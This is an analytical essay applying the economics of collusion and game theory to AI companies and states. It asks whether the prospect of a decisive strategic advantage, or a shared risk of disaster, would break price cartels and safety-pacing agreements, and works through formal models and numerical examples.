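# Would the Prospect of Decisive Advantage Break Collusion Among AI Powers?

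## When collusion holds, and what a decisive advantage in AI would mean

Collusion is cooperation between rivals at other people's expense. *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (2026) lists the usual losers as market competitors, consumers, or society as a whole. The standard example is a few manufacturers agreeing to keep their prices high. The companies and governments that control the most advanced AI could do something similar on a larger scale. Whether their collusion would last depends on what each of them would gain by breaking away. AI is unusual here because some people expect the first party with sufficiently powerful systems to be able to dominate all the others, perhaps permanently. A partner close to achieving that might not care about losing the benefits of collusion or about retaliation.

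Few organizations can build frontier AI, the most capable general models of the day. In a 2024 working paper, the economists Anton Korinek and Jai Vipra attributed this to the need for computing power, data and talent, and to economies of scale and scope that favor firms that are already large. They saw the leaders competing fiercely, but also a risk that the market would later tip toward one firm or a very few. The American leaders include Anthropic (Claude), OpenAI (ChatGPT), Google (Gemini) and SpaceXAI (Grok). Among states, the United States and China are the obvious pair to consider.

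Price is the simplest thing for companies to collude over. They could also slow development so that none has to spend as much on research to keep its place. Two states could agree on spheres of influence, each leaving the other's allies and markets alone. At worst, rulers and owners who no longer need human labor could all give ordinary people less, each confident that no rival will offer more. Such understandings can settle into accommodation, a stable state in which no rival tries to displace another. Antitrust officials are already considering the commercial versions. Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026) reports that Omeed Assefi, acting head of the US Justice Department's antitrust division, wanted a strong American AI industry whose members were not colluding on key technology.

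### What rivalry does for the public

In a market, rivalry protects buyers because a seller who charges too much loses them to another. Escrihuela-Villar (2026) writes in *On Collusion Sustainability and the Elasticity of Substitution* that when competitors agree to fix prices or restrict output, they operate closer to a shared monopoly, and wealth moves from consumers to producers. A similar argument applies to political power. *Extreme power concentration*, a guide from the careers-advice organization 80,000 Hours, lists rivalry as one reason for optimism. It argues that most of today's powerful people have an interest in preventing AI-enabled concentration of power because they might lose out.

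Citizens have less direct protection. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) argues that states look after their people largely because they need them as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. The need for an educated workforce and a motivated army pushed governments toward public schooling and wider political rights. Rentier states, which live on oil or similar revenue, do not depend on taxing their people, so they can buy the loyalty of the elite and the army and attend less to everyone else. Even totalitarian governments have so far needed human agents, who might refuse an order, but AI could supply policing as well as labor and revenue.

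That argument weakens the case for rivalry as a safeguard. If citizens add nothing to a state's strength, a government can neglect them without colluding with its rivals. *Gradual Disempowerment* also predicts that competition between states will speed up the handover to AI, because a country that keeps relying on humans for defense or administration may fall behind. Rivalry protects people only while they have something the rivals want. Collusion therefore does its harm during that period, when companies or governments would otherwise compete for people's work, spending or loyalty.

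The end of collusion does not always restore competition. When a price cartel collapses, the price war benefits customers. But if a member of an AI cartel breaks away by winning permanent dominance, the public ends up under the control of one power instead of several.

### The incentive constraint

Economists distinguish explicit collusion, in which rivals agree on terms, from tacit collusion, in which each holds back because it expects the others to do the same. *The Economics of Tacit Collusion* (Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues, 2003), a report for the European Commission's competition department, stresses that tacit collusion need not involve any communication. It may also be legal. Talking does help rivals settle the terms, however. The report points out that where products differ, a firm may not know whether its competitors would see a quality improvement as a breach of the understanding,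 or only a price cut. AI companies would face the same uncertainty with every new model.

Talking does not make the terms binding, though. Courts do not enforce price-fixing contracts, and no court can force the United States and China to keep an agreement. Both kinds of collusion last only while each member expects to do at least as well by continuing to cooperate as by defecting and facing the response, a condition called the incentive constraint.

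To write it down, suppose a member earns π_C in every period of collusion. If it defects, it earns a larger amount π_D once, while its rivals are still holding back. They respond by abandoning restraint for good, and the defector earns a lower amount, π_P, in every later period. Money next year is worth less than money now. The discount factor δ, a number between 0 and 1, is the present value of one unit of payoff received next period, so a higher δ means a more patient member. Staying in is worth

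π_C + δπ_C + δ²π_C + … = π_C/(1−δ).

Defecting is worth π_D now, plus a stream of π_P that starts one period later. Collusion therefore holds when

π_C/(1−δ) ≥ π_D + δπ_P/(1−δ).

Multiplying both sides by (1−δ) and collecting the terms in δ gives

δ ≥ δ* = (π_D − π_C)/(π_D − π_P).

The top of the fraction is the immediate gain from cheating, and the bottom is the drop from the year of cheating to the years of punishment. A member will defect if its δ is below the critical discount factor, δ*.

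Suppose two firms each earn 10 a year by colluding. A firm that undercuts the other captures the whole market for a year and earns 20, but the price war that follows leaves both with 0. Then δ* = (20−10)/(20−0) = 0.5. A firm with a δ of 0.6 values collusion at 10/0.4 = 25, so it keeps colluding. A firm with a δ of 0.4 values collusion at about 16.7, so it undercuts its rival to earn 20.

Ivaldi and colleagues get the same threshold for two identical firms and translate it into an interest rate. A firm that can borrow and lend freely at rate R has a discount factor of 1/(1+R), so a δ of 0.5 corresponds to interest of 100% a year. At 10%, the discount factor is about 0.91, and collusion is worth 110, compared with 20 from cheating. In theory, then, ordinary temptation is far too weak to break a two-firm cartel. The table applies four of their variations to the same case.

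| Change to the two-firm case | δ* | Example |
|---|---|---|
| n equal members instead of two | 1 − 1/n | 4 members: 0.75 |
| Rivals take T years to respond to cheating | (1/2)^(1/T) | 3 years: 0.79 |
| Each year, with probability μ, an outsider enters and wipes out that year's profits | 1/(2 − μ) | μ = 0.5: 0.67 |
| The market grows at rate g, with no new entrants | 1/(2(1 + g)) | 50% a year: 0.33 |

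A slow response to cheating undermines collusion on its own only if the delay is extreme. At 10% interest, a firm in the two-firm case would have to cheat for more than seven years without a response before defection became profitable. Market growth makes collusion easier to sustain because future shared profits become larger relative to the immediate gain from cheating. This matters for an industry expanding as fast as AI, although growing markets also tend to attract entrants.

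Collusion can fail in ways the formula doesn't show. Ivaldi and colleagues observe that a firm with a better product is harder to keep in a collusive agreement, since it gains more by cheating and has less to fear from weaker rivals. Threats of retaliation deter cheating only if the others would benefit from carrying them out. The formula also assumes that the betrayed parties survive to retaliate, which may not be true if the one-off prize is large enough.

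### Decisive strategic advantage and self-improving AI

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom called such a prize a decisive strategic advantage, which is now the usual term. He defined it as a level of technological and other advantages sufficient for "complete world domination", as quoted in *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence* (2023). That paper offers a narrower test, which is that the holder has an effective countermeasure to every move its opponents could make. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) includes permanence in its definition, so that the holder can secure the outcomes it prefers and sustain that position indefinitely. Both refinements matter for collusion, because a defector that can counter every move need not fear retaliation while its advantage lasts, and a permanent advantage would remove that fear for good.

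A decisive advantage over a nuclear power would be very hard to achieve. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) distinguishes "subnuclear dominance", which would let a state subdue adversaries while nuclear deterrence stayed intact, from a "strategic monopoly", which would overturn the nuclear balance and leave rivals at one state's mercy. Only the monopoly removes the threat of punishment. The strongest firm in a winner-take-all market gets nearly all the customers but has nothing close to a strategic monopoly, because it still answers to courts and governments and a later entrant may displace it.

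Most accounts of how anyone could get so far ahead rely on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, which speeds up the next round. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* uses the term strictly, for a system that designs and develops its own successor with full autonomy. No system had done this by mid-2026, and Anthropic did not consider it inevitable. A partial version had arrived, with Claude writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase as of May 2026, while people still chose most of the goals. Anthropic says the trend could stall because chips or energy run short, or because scale does not produce good research judgment, but it thinks this is unlikely.

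Self-improvement could turn a small lead into a big one because the leader's better systems do the next round of research faster. How far this goes depends on whether each improvement makes the next one easier or harder to find, which *Against racing to AGI* (2025) treats as a key uncertainty. Even if a follower stays just three months behind, the gap in capability grows as progress accelerates, because more progress happens in those three months.

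### Would the prospect break collusion?

Those who expect defection emphasize how quickly AI could advance. Leopold Aschenbrenner, quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), wrote that in a rapid intelligence explosion "a lead of mere months could be decisive", because months could separate roughly human-level systems from substantially superhuman ones. The survey also describes the claim that, past a certain point, the leader could hold or widen its lead indefinitely. If so, the gain from defecting is enormous and no punishment follows. Patience normally keeps a cartel together, but here it becomes a reason to leave, because a patient member values permanent dominance more. *Superintelligence Strategy* warns that the mere pursuit of a strategic monopoly could tempt rivals to act before they lose the chance, so even a member willing to share may move first out of fear.

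The opposing view is that a defector would probably not get far enough ahead. *Against racing to AGI* argues that very advanced AI might overwhelm a rival with nothing better than today's systems, yet give no decisive advantage over one whose systems are only slightly behind. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) adds that if AI spreads gradually through economies, as the technologies of the Industrial Revolution did, the leading state need not gain a decisive military advantage. Rivals who see early where a project is heading can also interfere with it. On these assumptions, defecting brings only a temporary gain, because the others catch up and restraint collapses. States then weigh that gain against the loss of future cooperation, as they ordinarily would, and the comparison strongly favors continuing to collude.

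So the dispute is mostly about how large a lead a defector could open before the others respond, and how large a lead it would need. *Demonstrating Restraint* says it is "not at all clear" that a decisive advantage will be possible, but expects foreign governments to worry about one anyway. That worry may be enough to make a government defect, since one that wrongly believes it can achieve dominance has the same reason to defect as one that is right.

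### Cartels and safety agreements

An agreement to slow AI development for safety is also an agreement among rivals to compete less. A cartel enriches its members at outsiders' expense, whereas pacing, which means limiting the speed of development so that safety work can keep up, is supposed to protect outsiders from a danger they never chose, but one agreement can do both. After the heads of several AI companies spoke in favor of pacing in September 2026, paying subscribers sued. Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, reports that the subscribers objected only to companies agreeing to slow down together, not to a company slowing down on its own. But a company that slows down alone may lose its place. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) describes AI safety as a collective action problem for this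 reason, and argues that the mere possibility of antitrust action, well founded or not, can deter companies from cooperating on it.

The incentive constraint applies even to companies with good motives. A company that has promised to pause still compares the value of keeping the promise with the value of pressing ahead in secret. The payoffs change, however, because a disaster would hurt the members too. Suppose, in the worked case, that the year of cheating carried a one-in-four chance of a disaster that wiped out the cheat's profits. The expected gain would fall from 20 to 15, and δ* from 0.5 to 0.33. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) uses a formal model to study when a shared danger of this kind is enough to make profit-seeking firms hold back without government help, and suggests that its results might also apply to the United States and China. It finds that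 restraint is harder to sustain when firms can hide their internal progress for longer, just as a price-cutter gains from slow detection.

If the prospect of dominance makes defection irresistible, it breaks safety agreements as well as cartels, which makes it hard to want as a cure for collusion. Inspections would help prevent secret defection by letting AI companies verify each other's restraint, but they would also help a cartel police its members.

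## How a decisive prize changes the economics of collusion

The prospect of dominance changes the incentive constraint. The gain from defecting might be far larger, and if defection succeeds, nobody can retaliate. The rivals face the same temptation, so a member that stays loyal may lose everything to one that defects.

To put this into the formula, let p be the chance that a defection ends in dominance and π_M the yearly profit of the winner. If the attempt fails, the defector earns the punishment profit π_P as before. Collusion then holds when

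π_C/(1−δ) ≥ π_D + δ[pπ_M + (1−p)π_P]/(1−δ).

When p = 0, this is the ordinary constraint. As p rises, the last term gives more weight to monopoly profit and less to punishment, so the right-hand side grows.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are illustrative and don't estimate anything about real AI companies. Two members each earn 10 a year by colluding, and both have a discount factor of 0.9, so continuing to collude is worth 10/(1 − 0.9) = 100. A defector earns 20 in the year it defects. Unless it gains dominance, a price war then leaves it with 0 a year. Without any prospect of dominance, defecting is worth 20 and colluding is worth 100, so neither member defects.

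Now suppose that success brings monopoly profit of 20 a year forever, starting the year after the defection. That stream is worth 0.9 × 20/0.1 = 180 today, so defecting with a chance p of success is worth 20 + 180p. This exceeds the 100 from continuing to collude when p is above 80/180, or 44%. The prize here is modest, since the winner only takes over the rival's half of the existing profits. If dominance pays ten times as much, 200 a year, the stream is worth 1,800 and defection is more profitable than collusion when the chance of success is above 4.4%.

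A temporary lead is much less tempting. Suppose success is certain, but the rival catches up after T years of monopoly at 20 a year and the price war starts then. Defection is worth

20 + 20(0.9 + 0.9² + … + 0.9^T) = 20 + 180(1 − 0.9^T).

Five years of monopoly bring this to about 94, and six years to about 104, so defecting is worthwhile only if the lead lasts about six years after the year of the defection. If the prize is 200 a year, however, a single year of monopoly is worth 180 today, which is enough to justify defecting. Fast catch-up therefore protects collusion if a short lead brings ordinary profits, but does little if that lead is enormously valuable.

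The rival's temptation to break out reduces the value of staying loyal. Suppose that each year there is a 10% chance that the rival breaks out and leaves the loser nothing. The agreement survives from one year to the next with probability 0.9, so a loyal member values it at 10/(1 − 0.9 × 0.9) = 52.6 instead of 100. That is still more than the 20 from an ordinary price cut. But a gamble on dominance can now look attractive with a much lower chance of success, provided the member moves before its rival does.

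| Yearly chance that the rival breaks out | Value of staying in | Defection pays above this chance of success (prize of 20 a year) | Same, with a prize of 200 a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100 | 44% | 4.4% |
| 10% | 52.6 | 18% | 1.8% |
| 30% | 27.0 | 3.9% | 0.4% |

Fear of defection can reinforce itself. If each member sees that the other's threshold has fallen, each has reason to think the other more likely to defect, which lowers its own threshold again.

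The table oversimplifies by treating the attempt as now or never. A member whose chances are improving has a reason to wait. Suppose its chance of success is 50% this year and would be 60% next year, with the smaller prize. Defecting now is worth 110. Colluding for one more year and then defecting is worth 10 + 0.9 × 128, or about 125, so the member waits. If there is a 10% chance that the rival moves first, waiting is still slightly better, at about 114. If the chance is 20%, waiting is worth only 102, and the member defects at once. An agreement can therefore look stable for years while one member prepares to defect.

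In the example, patience still helps collusion, but only up to a limit. Raising δ from 0.9 to 0.99 raises the threshold for the smaller prize from 44% to about 49%. However patient the members become, the threshold never rises above π_C/π_M, which is 50% for the smaller prize and 5% for the larger one, so patience can't sustain the agreement if the chance of success is higher than that. When the attempt is expensive, patience encourages defection. A defector that spends so heavily on its bid that it loses 50 in the first year needs an 83% chance of success at a δ of 0.9 but only 53% at 0.99. A bid for dominance in AI would presumably be more like this than like a price cut, because it would require a lot of computing power before it earned anything.

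### A known last round and an uncertain end

Suppose both members know that year ten is the last in which either can punish the other. In year ten, neither has future cooperation to protect, so both defect. In year nine, each knows that the other will defect next year regardless, so each gains nothing from restraint and both defect then too. The same reasoning applies to year eight, and so on back to year one, so the agreement never starts. Economists call this unraveling.

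If everyone agreed on the year in which an AI system would first give its owner a decisive advantage, collusion would unravel backward from that year. But nobody knows the date. If the relationship instead has a probability ρ of ending each year, members discount next year's profits by (1−ρ)δ rather than δ, as Ivaldi and colleagues show, and they never reach a year they know is the last. For two firms tempted only by an ordinary price cut, collusion requires (1−ρ)δ to be at least 0.5. At a δ of 0.9, it survives any risk of ending up to 44% a year.

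Market growth can offset the risk that a collusive arrangement will end. Growth of 11% a year cancels a 10% yearly risk, and growth of 43% cancels a 30% risk. An industry whose profits grew that fast could keep colluding on price even if its members expected the arrangement to be short-lived.

The risk needn't stay constant, however. Suppose everyone expects it to climb as AI improves, and to stay above 44% from some known year onward. Collusion will fail in that year, which effectively makes the year before it the last round, and the unraveling starts again from there. Uncertainty about when the breakthrough will come helps only if members are also unsure when the risk will become too great. Wide disagreement about AI timelines may therefore sustain collusion better than a shared belief that timelines are long.

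### Large temptations that pass

Economists have studied what cartels do when cheating becomes temporarily more profitable than usual. Rotemberg and Saloner (1986), in *A Supergame-Theoretic Model of Price Wars during Booms*, find that the temptation to undercut is often greatest when demand is high. Their working paper, *A Supergame-Theoretic Model of Business Cycles and Price Wars During Booms* (1984), assumes that the firms are identical and expect to compete forever. Demand varies randomly and independently from period to period, and every firm sees its current level before setting prices. If any firm cheats, prices become competitive permanently. A boom raises the immediate gain from cheating without changing the punishment, because current demand does not predict future demand.

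In the worked example, a firm that undercuts in a normal year gains an extra 10 but gives up future collusive profits worth 90 today. Cheating would be profitable only if a one-year boom raised each firm's share to more than 90, nine times the usual amount. Even then, the cartel could survive. If each firm would earn 150 at the monopoly price during the boom, they can lower the price until each earns 90 and neither gains by undercutting. Rotemberg and Saloner likewise find in their model that above some level of demand, firms collude less fully instead of abandoning collusion. Open price wars occur in booms only if firms must choose between full collusion and none.

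Their evidence includes the American car industry, where output rose by 45% in 1955 and fell by 44% the next year. The data fit competitive pricing in the boom year and collusive pricing in the years before and after. The theory applies less consistently when firms choose quantities instead of prices, because some kinds of growth in demand then make cheating less attractive.

This result applies well to a sudden surge in demand for AI services, which companies could respond to by colluding at somewhat lower prices, but not to a chance at dominance. Cutting the price in a boom works because it reduces what a member can gain by cheating, whereas cheaper subscriptions wouldn't reduce the value of dominating everyone else. The members of Rotemberg and Saloner's cartel also know that the boom will pass and that they will all still be in business.

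Changes in patience have a similar moderating effect. Dal Bó (2007), in *Tacit collusion under interest rate fluctuations*, studies identical firms that compete on price and share a discount factor that changes at random every period, which they observe before setting prices. Higher discount factors support higher prices. More surprisingly, volatility lowers collusive prices and profits even if the average discount factor stays the same. Firms can't earn more than the monopoly profit in patient periods and have to accept less in impatient ones, so their average profit falls. This weakens the threat of losing future profits in every period.

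If two firms' discount factor is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0.2 and 1, Dal Bó's formula implies that they can sustain full monopoly profit whenever the discount factor is above about 0.43. At 0.3, they can still sustain about 69% of monopoly profit. Over time they average about 92%, compared with 100% if the discount factor were fixed at its mean of 0.6. If the mean were below 0.5, two firms could not collude at all.

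Dal Bó notes that the discount factor may also reflect the risk that a product becomes obsolete and the time it takes to detect cheating. Alarming news about AI progress could act like a low draw of the discount factor in the model, making companies compete slightly harder without ending the collusion. But the model draws the discount factor independently each period, so firms can't use a bad year to predict the next. News that decisive AI is closer would probably have a lasting effect, lowering the discount factor in later years as well, which would damage collusion more.

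### Innovation

Innovation is one of the standard reasons for expecting collusion to fail. *Swimming in Dark Water* (2026), a study of a bid-rigging cartel among road builders in the Swiss canton of Ticino, counts the near absence of innovation among the conditions that favored stable collusion. The argument comes from Ivaldi and colleagues, who add a drastic innovation to their two-firm model. Each year, with probability ρ, one of the firms makes a discovery that drives the other out of the market, and each firm is equally likely to be the lucky one. Collusion on price then requires

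δ ≥ 1/(2(1−ρ)).

At ρ = 0.1 the critical discount factor is 0.56, and at 0.3 it is 0.71. At 0.5 or above, no firm is patient enough to collude. Ivaldi and colleagues conclude that antitrust authorities can worry less about collusion in markets driven by innovation.

The value of the breakthrough doesn't appear in this condition. A firm that cheats on price has the same chance of making the breakthrough as one that keeps colluding, so its value adds the same amount to both sides and cancels out. In this model, innovation weakens collusion only by shortening its expected life. With a δ of 0.9, two companies could keep fixing prices while racing for a breakthrough worth a thousand times their current profits, as long as the yearly chance of a breakthrough stayed below 44%.

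So a huge prize breaks an agreement only if breaking it improves a member's chance of winning. Breaking an agreement on the pace of development improves that chance directly. Undercutting on price might improve it indirectly, since more customers could mean more money for research. The argument that a decisive advantage makes defection irresistible therefore applies much more strongly to a pact to slow down than to a pact to keep prices high, and one pact could break down while the other continued.

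In some markets, a price cut is more likely to make a firm dominant. Ivaldi and colleagues discuss products that become more useful as more people use them. A firm that cuts its price can gain customers, which attracts more customers, until it holds most of the market. Rivals are limited in how they can respond because customers are locked in. Ivaldi and colleagues think this kind of winner-take-all competition is poorly suited to collusion. How closely AI services resemble it depends on how easily customers can switch.

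Irreversible investment raises a similar problem. Once a firm breaks an understanding by building too much capacity, its rivals cannot make it undo the expansion. If demand is constant and capacity never wears out, Ivaldi and colleagues report, firms cannot collude. If demand grows or capacity wears out quickly, the effect is ambiguous, because a firm that jumps ahead today can be overtaken in the next round of investment. Chips and AI models both age fast, which favors the ambiguous case, but a decisive advantage would be permanent, like capacity that never wears out.

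Ivaldi and colleagues call collusion on research itself "very unlikely", because research is hard to observe, its results are uncertain, and years may pass before anyone sees them. Theory does allow for it under other assumptions. In *Strategic R&D Investment Under Uncertainty*, firms tacitly hold back their research and punish a deviation by returning to a race to invest first. This punishment works only if the firms notice the deviation while a race is still possible.

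*Product Innovation and Stability of Collusion* (Poddar and Saha, 2010) models two firms that each decide every period whether to pay for research that makes their products less alike. Both profit if the products differ, because they then compete less, so each would like the other to pay. If either fails to contribute, both stop contributing for good. This conflict arises only when the cost of research lies in a certain range. In the middle of that range, the critical discount factor is 0.49 when the firms compete on quantity and 0.66 when they compete on price. The paper's formulas imply that a discount factor of 0.9 sustains cooperation over about 90% of that range under quantity competition and 85% under price competition.

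Poddar and Saha's result is good evidence that research agreements aren't unstable in general, but weak evidence about a pact that one member could break by secretly doing more research. Their model is almost the reverse of an AI race. Defecting means doing too little research, and the whole benefit disappears after one period, so nobody can build up a lead.

### When the loser cannot come back

UC3nomics' *Firms not only produce and collude…. They kill each other…* explains that, under the folk theorem of repeated games, firms that hardly discount the future can sustain almost any division of profits that leaves each better off than the worst outcome the others could force on it. But the theorem assumes that every firm stays in the game.

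*When Does Predation Dominate Collusion?* (Wiseman 2016) drops that assumption. In its model, firms can go bankrupt, and a bankrupt firm never returns. Each firm's financial strength varies randomly and is visible to all, and a stronger firm is more likely to survive a price war. Firms that share the market peacefully don't go bankrupt. If no new firms enter, sufficiently patient firms cannot collude for long, because in every equilibrium a price war starts almost at once and lasts until at most one firm remains.

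If two firms colluded, they would share one monopoly profit. But a firm that happens to be much stronger than its rival can start a price war that it will probably win. Over time, chance would put each firm in that position, so each could secure more than half of the total profit by waiting for its turn and then attacking. They can't both have more than half, so one must be driven out before its turn comes. The firm that is ahead now sees this and attacks while it still can. Its weaker rival would gladly promise it most of the future profits, but would have no reason to keep the promise once it became strong.

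Wiseman's general condition is that the chance of winning from the most favorable position, multiplied by monopoly profit, exceeds an equal share of the collusive profit. For two firms splitting a monopoly profit, the chance must exceed one half, the same limit that the worked example reached as δ approached 1. Wiseman adds that no firm needs such a chance today, as long as the balance of strength keeps shifting and will eventually favor each side.

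Wiseman suggests applying the model to countries whose military strength varies, with actual wars in place of price wars. In that case, a large shift in power could cause a conflict now even if the shift is gradual. This counts against the view that slow AI progress keeps accommodation safe, because gradual progress prevents a sudden breakout but doesn't stop the balance of power from shifting.

The result depends on several conditions that AI might not meet. Firms have to be very patient. At ordinary levels of patience, Wiseman finds cases where collusion survives, sometimes because the stronger firm receives a larger share. Attackers must also be able to ruin a rival without being sure to ruin themselves. And monopoly has to be worth enough compared with sharing the market. If two firms together earn one and a half times what a monopolist would, the attacker needs a better than 75% chance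 of winning. If their products are so different that together they earn twice the monopoly profit, even a certain win gains the attacker nothing. That last case might fit quite well for a company that mainly wants revenue, but it would be a bad fit for a ruler who wants power over others for its own sake.

The threat of entry can also help sustain collusion, although newcomers ordinarily make it harder by competing away its profits. In Wiseman's model, a potential entrant might risk a price war against a single monopolist but not against several established firms acting together, so each firm has a reason to keep the others in business. A researcher interviewed by Quartz about the ride-hailing companies Uber and Lyft described a similar model. If Lyft got into trouble while a stronger entrant was waiting, Uber would ease off to help it survive. Without the threat of entry, the same weakness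 could set off a war for monopoly.

Two AI leaders worried about a third might tolerate each other as allies against it. But a decisive strategic advantage is by definition strong enough to keep everyone else out, so a leader that gained one would not need allies against newcomers.

The threat of elimination can also hold a cartel together on unequal terms. *Oligopolistic equilibrium and financial constraints* finds that the possibility of bankruptcy raises the largest joint profit that two unequal firms can sustain by tacit collusion, and that most of the benefit goes to the more efficient firm. The weaker one accepts less in order to survive. But the paper also finds that when the firms are patient enough, the stronger one does better by driving its rival out. Fershtman and Pakes (2000), in *A Dynamic Oligopoly with Collusion and Price Wars*, also find that collusion is hard to sustain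 when one firm is likely to leave the market soon.

### Innovation that leaves collusion intact

Much innovation is not a bid for dominance, and in some models it does not undermine collusion. Fershtman and Pakes simulate an industry in which firms differ in quality, invest to improve, and can enter or leave. When the firms collude, buyers get more and higher-quality products than under competition, though often at higher prices. This suggests that collusion can last a long time while firms keep improving their products.

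Rivals may also expect to collude after an innovation and compete only over the terms. *Incentives for Process Innovation in a Collusive Duopoly* considers two suppliers who know they will collude next period and bargain over the gains. Either can invest now in a cheaper production process. A successful innovator gets a larger share of the collusive profit because it could do better on its own if the bargaining failed, but the incentive to innovate is still smaller than under competition. Since the model assumes later collusion, it can't show that collusion would survive a breakthrough. It does show that moving ahead of a rival and breaking with it are separate decisions. An AI company could use a temporary lead to demand better terms while staying in the agreement.

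New products can even support collusion. In *Effects of discount factor distribution in repeated games*, Masuda imagines two firms for which a new model raises profit that year only if the firm released none the year before. If neither firm releases anything, a defector can cut its price and launch a new model at once. If both release a model every year, buyers get used to it and the releases bring no extra profit, so a defector can gain only from the price cut. If a price cut doubles a firm's profit for the year and a fresh model doubles it again, collusion requires a δ of at least 0.75 when the firms never release anything, 0.59 when they release every other year, and 0.5 when they release every year.

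Constant minor releases from AI companies could therefore coexist with collusion, and might even help sustain it by leaving no company with a stock of unreleased improvements to defect with. This works in Masuda's model because another release every year is worthless. It would fail if one company could withhold a much stronger system and use it privately to pull further ahead.

### After a defection

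Competition resumes at once if a bid for dominance fails, but if the bid succeeds, competition resumes only when the lead ends, which could be after six years, as in the worked example, or never.

In Wiseman's model, if new firms can enter the market, buyers may face a stable cartel charging the monopoly price from the start. If new firms can't enter, collusion fails, and buyers enjoy low prices during the price war but then face a single monopolist.

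A very large prize makes members willing to gamble on poor odds, so any single attempt is more likely to fail. This is only partly reassuring, because the prize remains after a failed attempt. The members go back to competing with the same reason to seek dominance as before, but without an agreement to restrain them. If open rivalry of this kind carries a 5% chance each year that someone wins permanent dominance, the chance that this happens within fourteen years is just over 50%.

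## Formal models of AI races with a shared risk of disaster

A shared danger of disaster could hold rivals back even when they cannot punish one another, but only if the danger outweighs the prize of winning.

In the earlier worked example, colluding was worth 100 today, and a bid for the larger prize was worthwhile if its chance of success was above 4.4%. If the bid also carries a 25% chance of a disaster that ends everyone's profits from the next year on, the threshold rises only to 5.9%. A company certain of winning would go ahead unless the chance of disaster was above about 96%, or 56% for the smaller prize. The risk of going out of business does little to deter a company that stands to gain eighteen times what it risks. A disaster would offset a very large prize only if it were very likely, or if the players regarded it as much worse than losing all their profits.

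### Teams that cut corners

Most later work starts from the model in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016). Several teams race to build the first powerful AI, and each can go faster by taking fewer safety precautions. The paper solves for the Nash equilibrium, in which no team would gain by changing its own choice alone. In this equilibrium, more teams and more enmity between them can increase the danger, especially if taking risks matters more than skill. The three researchers were surprised to find that information also increases the danger. A team that knows a rival is close behind has more reason to cut corners than one that can only guess.

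In the model, each team chooses its precautions once, so no team can hold back on the condition that the others do too. The model also assumes that a disaster can't be worse for a team than losing to its bitterest enemy. Both assumptions make restraint look harder than it might be.

### Racing and pacing

In Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, two firms can respond to each other. Each chooses a speed of development between 0 (pausing) and 1 (racing) and can change it at any time. A firm's capability is the total of its development so far. A safety threshold, which represents the state of safety research and institutional preparedness, rises at a constant speed g, more slowly than a racing firm's capability. There is no danger until the more capable firm passes the threshold. After that, a disaster can strike at any moment and end both firms' profits for good. The rate at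 which disasters strike, called the hazard, stays level or rises as that firm gets further above the threshold. Pausing removes the danger only once the threshold has caught up.

Before any disaster, a firm with capability A whose rival has capability A′ earns profit at the rate

e^(αA − βA′), where α > β > 0.

Each firm's profit rises at rate α with its own progress and falls at rate β with its rival's. Since α is larger than β, both firms gain when both advance.

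If two equal firms race, their profits grow at the rate α−β. If both keep pace with safety instead, their profits grow at only g(α−β), but without danger. Racing together therefore adds (1−g)(α−β) to growth, and both firms are better off keeping pace with safety if the hazard is higher than that. If a firm's rival will race regardless, slowing to speed g reduces the firm's growth by (1−g)α, because the rival's progress hurts it either way. The firm will slow down alone only if the hazard exceeds this larger amount.

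These two amounts are the cutoffs in Fudenberg and Koh's main result, which covers strategies that depend only on the current capabilities and the state of safety:

- If the hazard is below (1−g)(α−β), racing is an equilibrium and permanent pacing is not.
- Between the two cutoffs, racing and pacing are both equilibria.
- If the hazard is above (1−g)α, pacing is an equilibrium and permanent racing is not.

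When the hazard grows with the distance above safety, Fudenberg and Koh use an "effective hazard", the constant rate that would make racing from the threshold as valuable as it is under the growing hazard.

If α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, the cutoffs are 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 and 0.5 × 2 = 1. The model has no fixed unit of time. If the unit is a decade, profits grow by about 10% a year when both firms race and 5% when both pace. Firms can then sustain pacing once the hazard reaches about 5% a year, and permanent racing stops being an equilibrium at about 10% a year.

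In the middle region, firms can race even though both would rather not. At a hazard of 0.9 and a discount rate of 3 per decade, pacing is worth 0.4 for each unit of current profit and racing only 0.345. Fudenberg and Koh consider a firm that is slightly ahead, right at the safety threshold, against a rival that always races. The leader gets 0.3396 if it stays at the threshold until the rival draws level and then resumes racing, and 0.3448 if it races from the start. It therefore does slightly worse by slowing down alone, even though both firms would benefit from slowing down together.

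Faster safety progress makes pacing easier to sustain. Patience also helps if the hazard rises as AI gets further ahead of safety, because the worst danger then comes late in a race. In the earlier example of an expensive bid for dominance, patience had the opposite effect because the profits came late and danger was not a factor.

A leader that starts far above the safety threshold races forever, because waiting for safety to catch up would mean giving up too much growth while remaining exposed to the hazard. AI companies that are well past the point of safe development may therefore be harder to restrain than one would expect from the cutoffs.

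### Hidden progress

The cutoffs apply when each firm sees the other's capability at once, but AI companies use models internally before they release them. Fudenberg and Koh add a fixed detection lag L, during which a new capability stays hidden, earns no profit and causes no danger. A firm that starts racing in secret gains a lead of (1−g)L before its rival can react, and keeps it because the rival cannot go faster than speed 1.

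With a constant hazard λ and a discount rate r, their formula for the value of defecting, per unit of profit, simplifies to

1/a − e^(−aL)(1/a − 1/b), where a = r − α + βg + λ and b = r − α + β + λ.

Pacing is worth 1/(r − g(α−β)). At intermediate hazards, the value of defecting rises with the lag, L, until it equals the value of pacing at L*, the longest lag at which pacing holds. The table gives L* for the worked case, again with a discount rate of 3 per decade.

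| Hazard per decade | Chance of disaster per year | Longest lag at which pacing survives |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 4% | None |
| 0.6 | 6% | 0.9 years |
| 0.75 | 7% | 2.7 years |
| 0.9 | 9% | 6.1 years |
| 1.1 | 10% | Any lag |

Above the upper cutoff, a firm would not race even if nobody were watching, because the danger outweighs the benefit of the extra capability. Bad outcomes are still possible when progress is hidden, because both firms racing is a Nash equilibrium at every lag, whatever the hazard.

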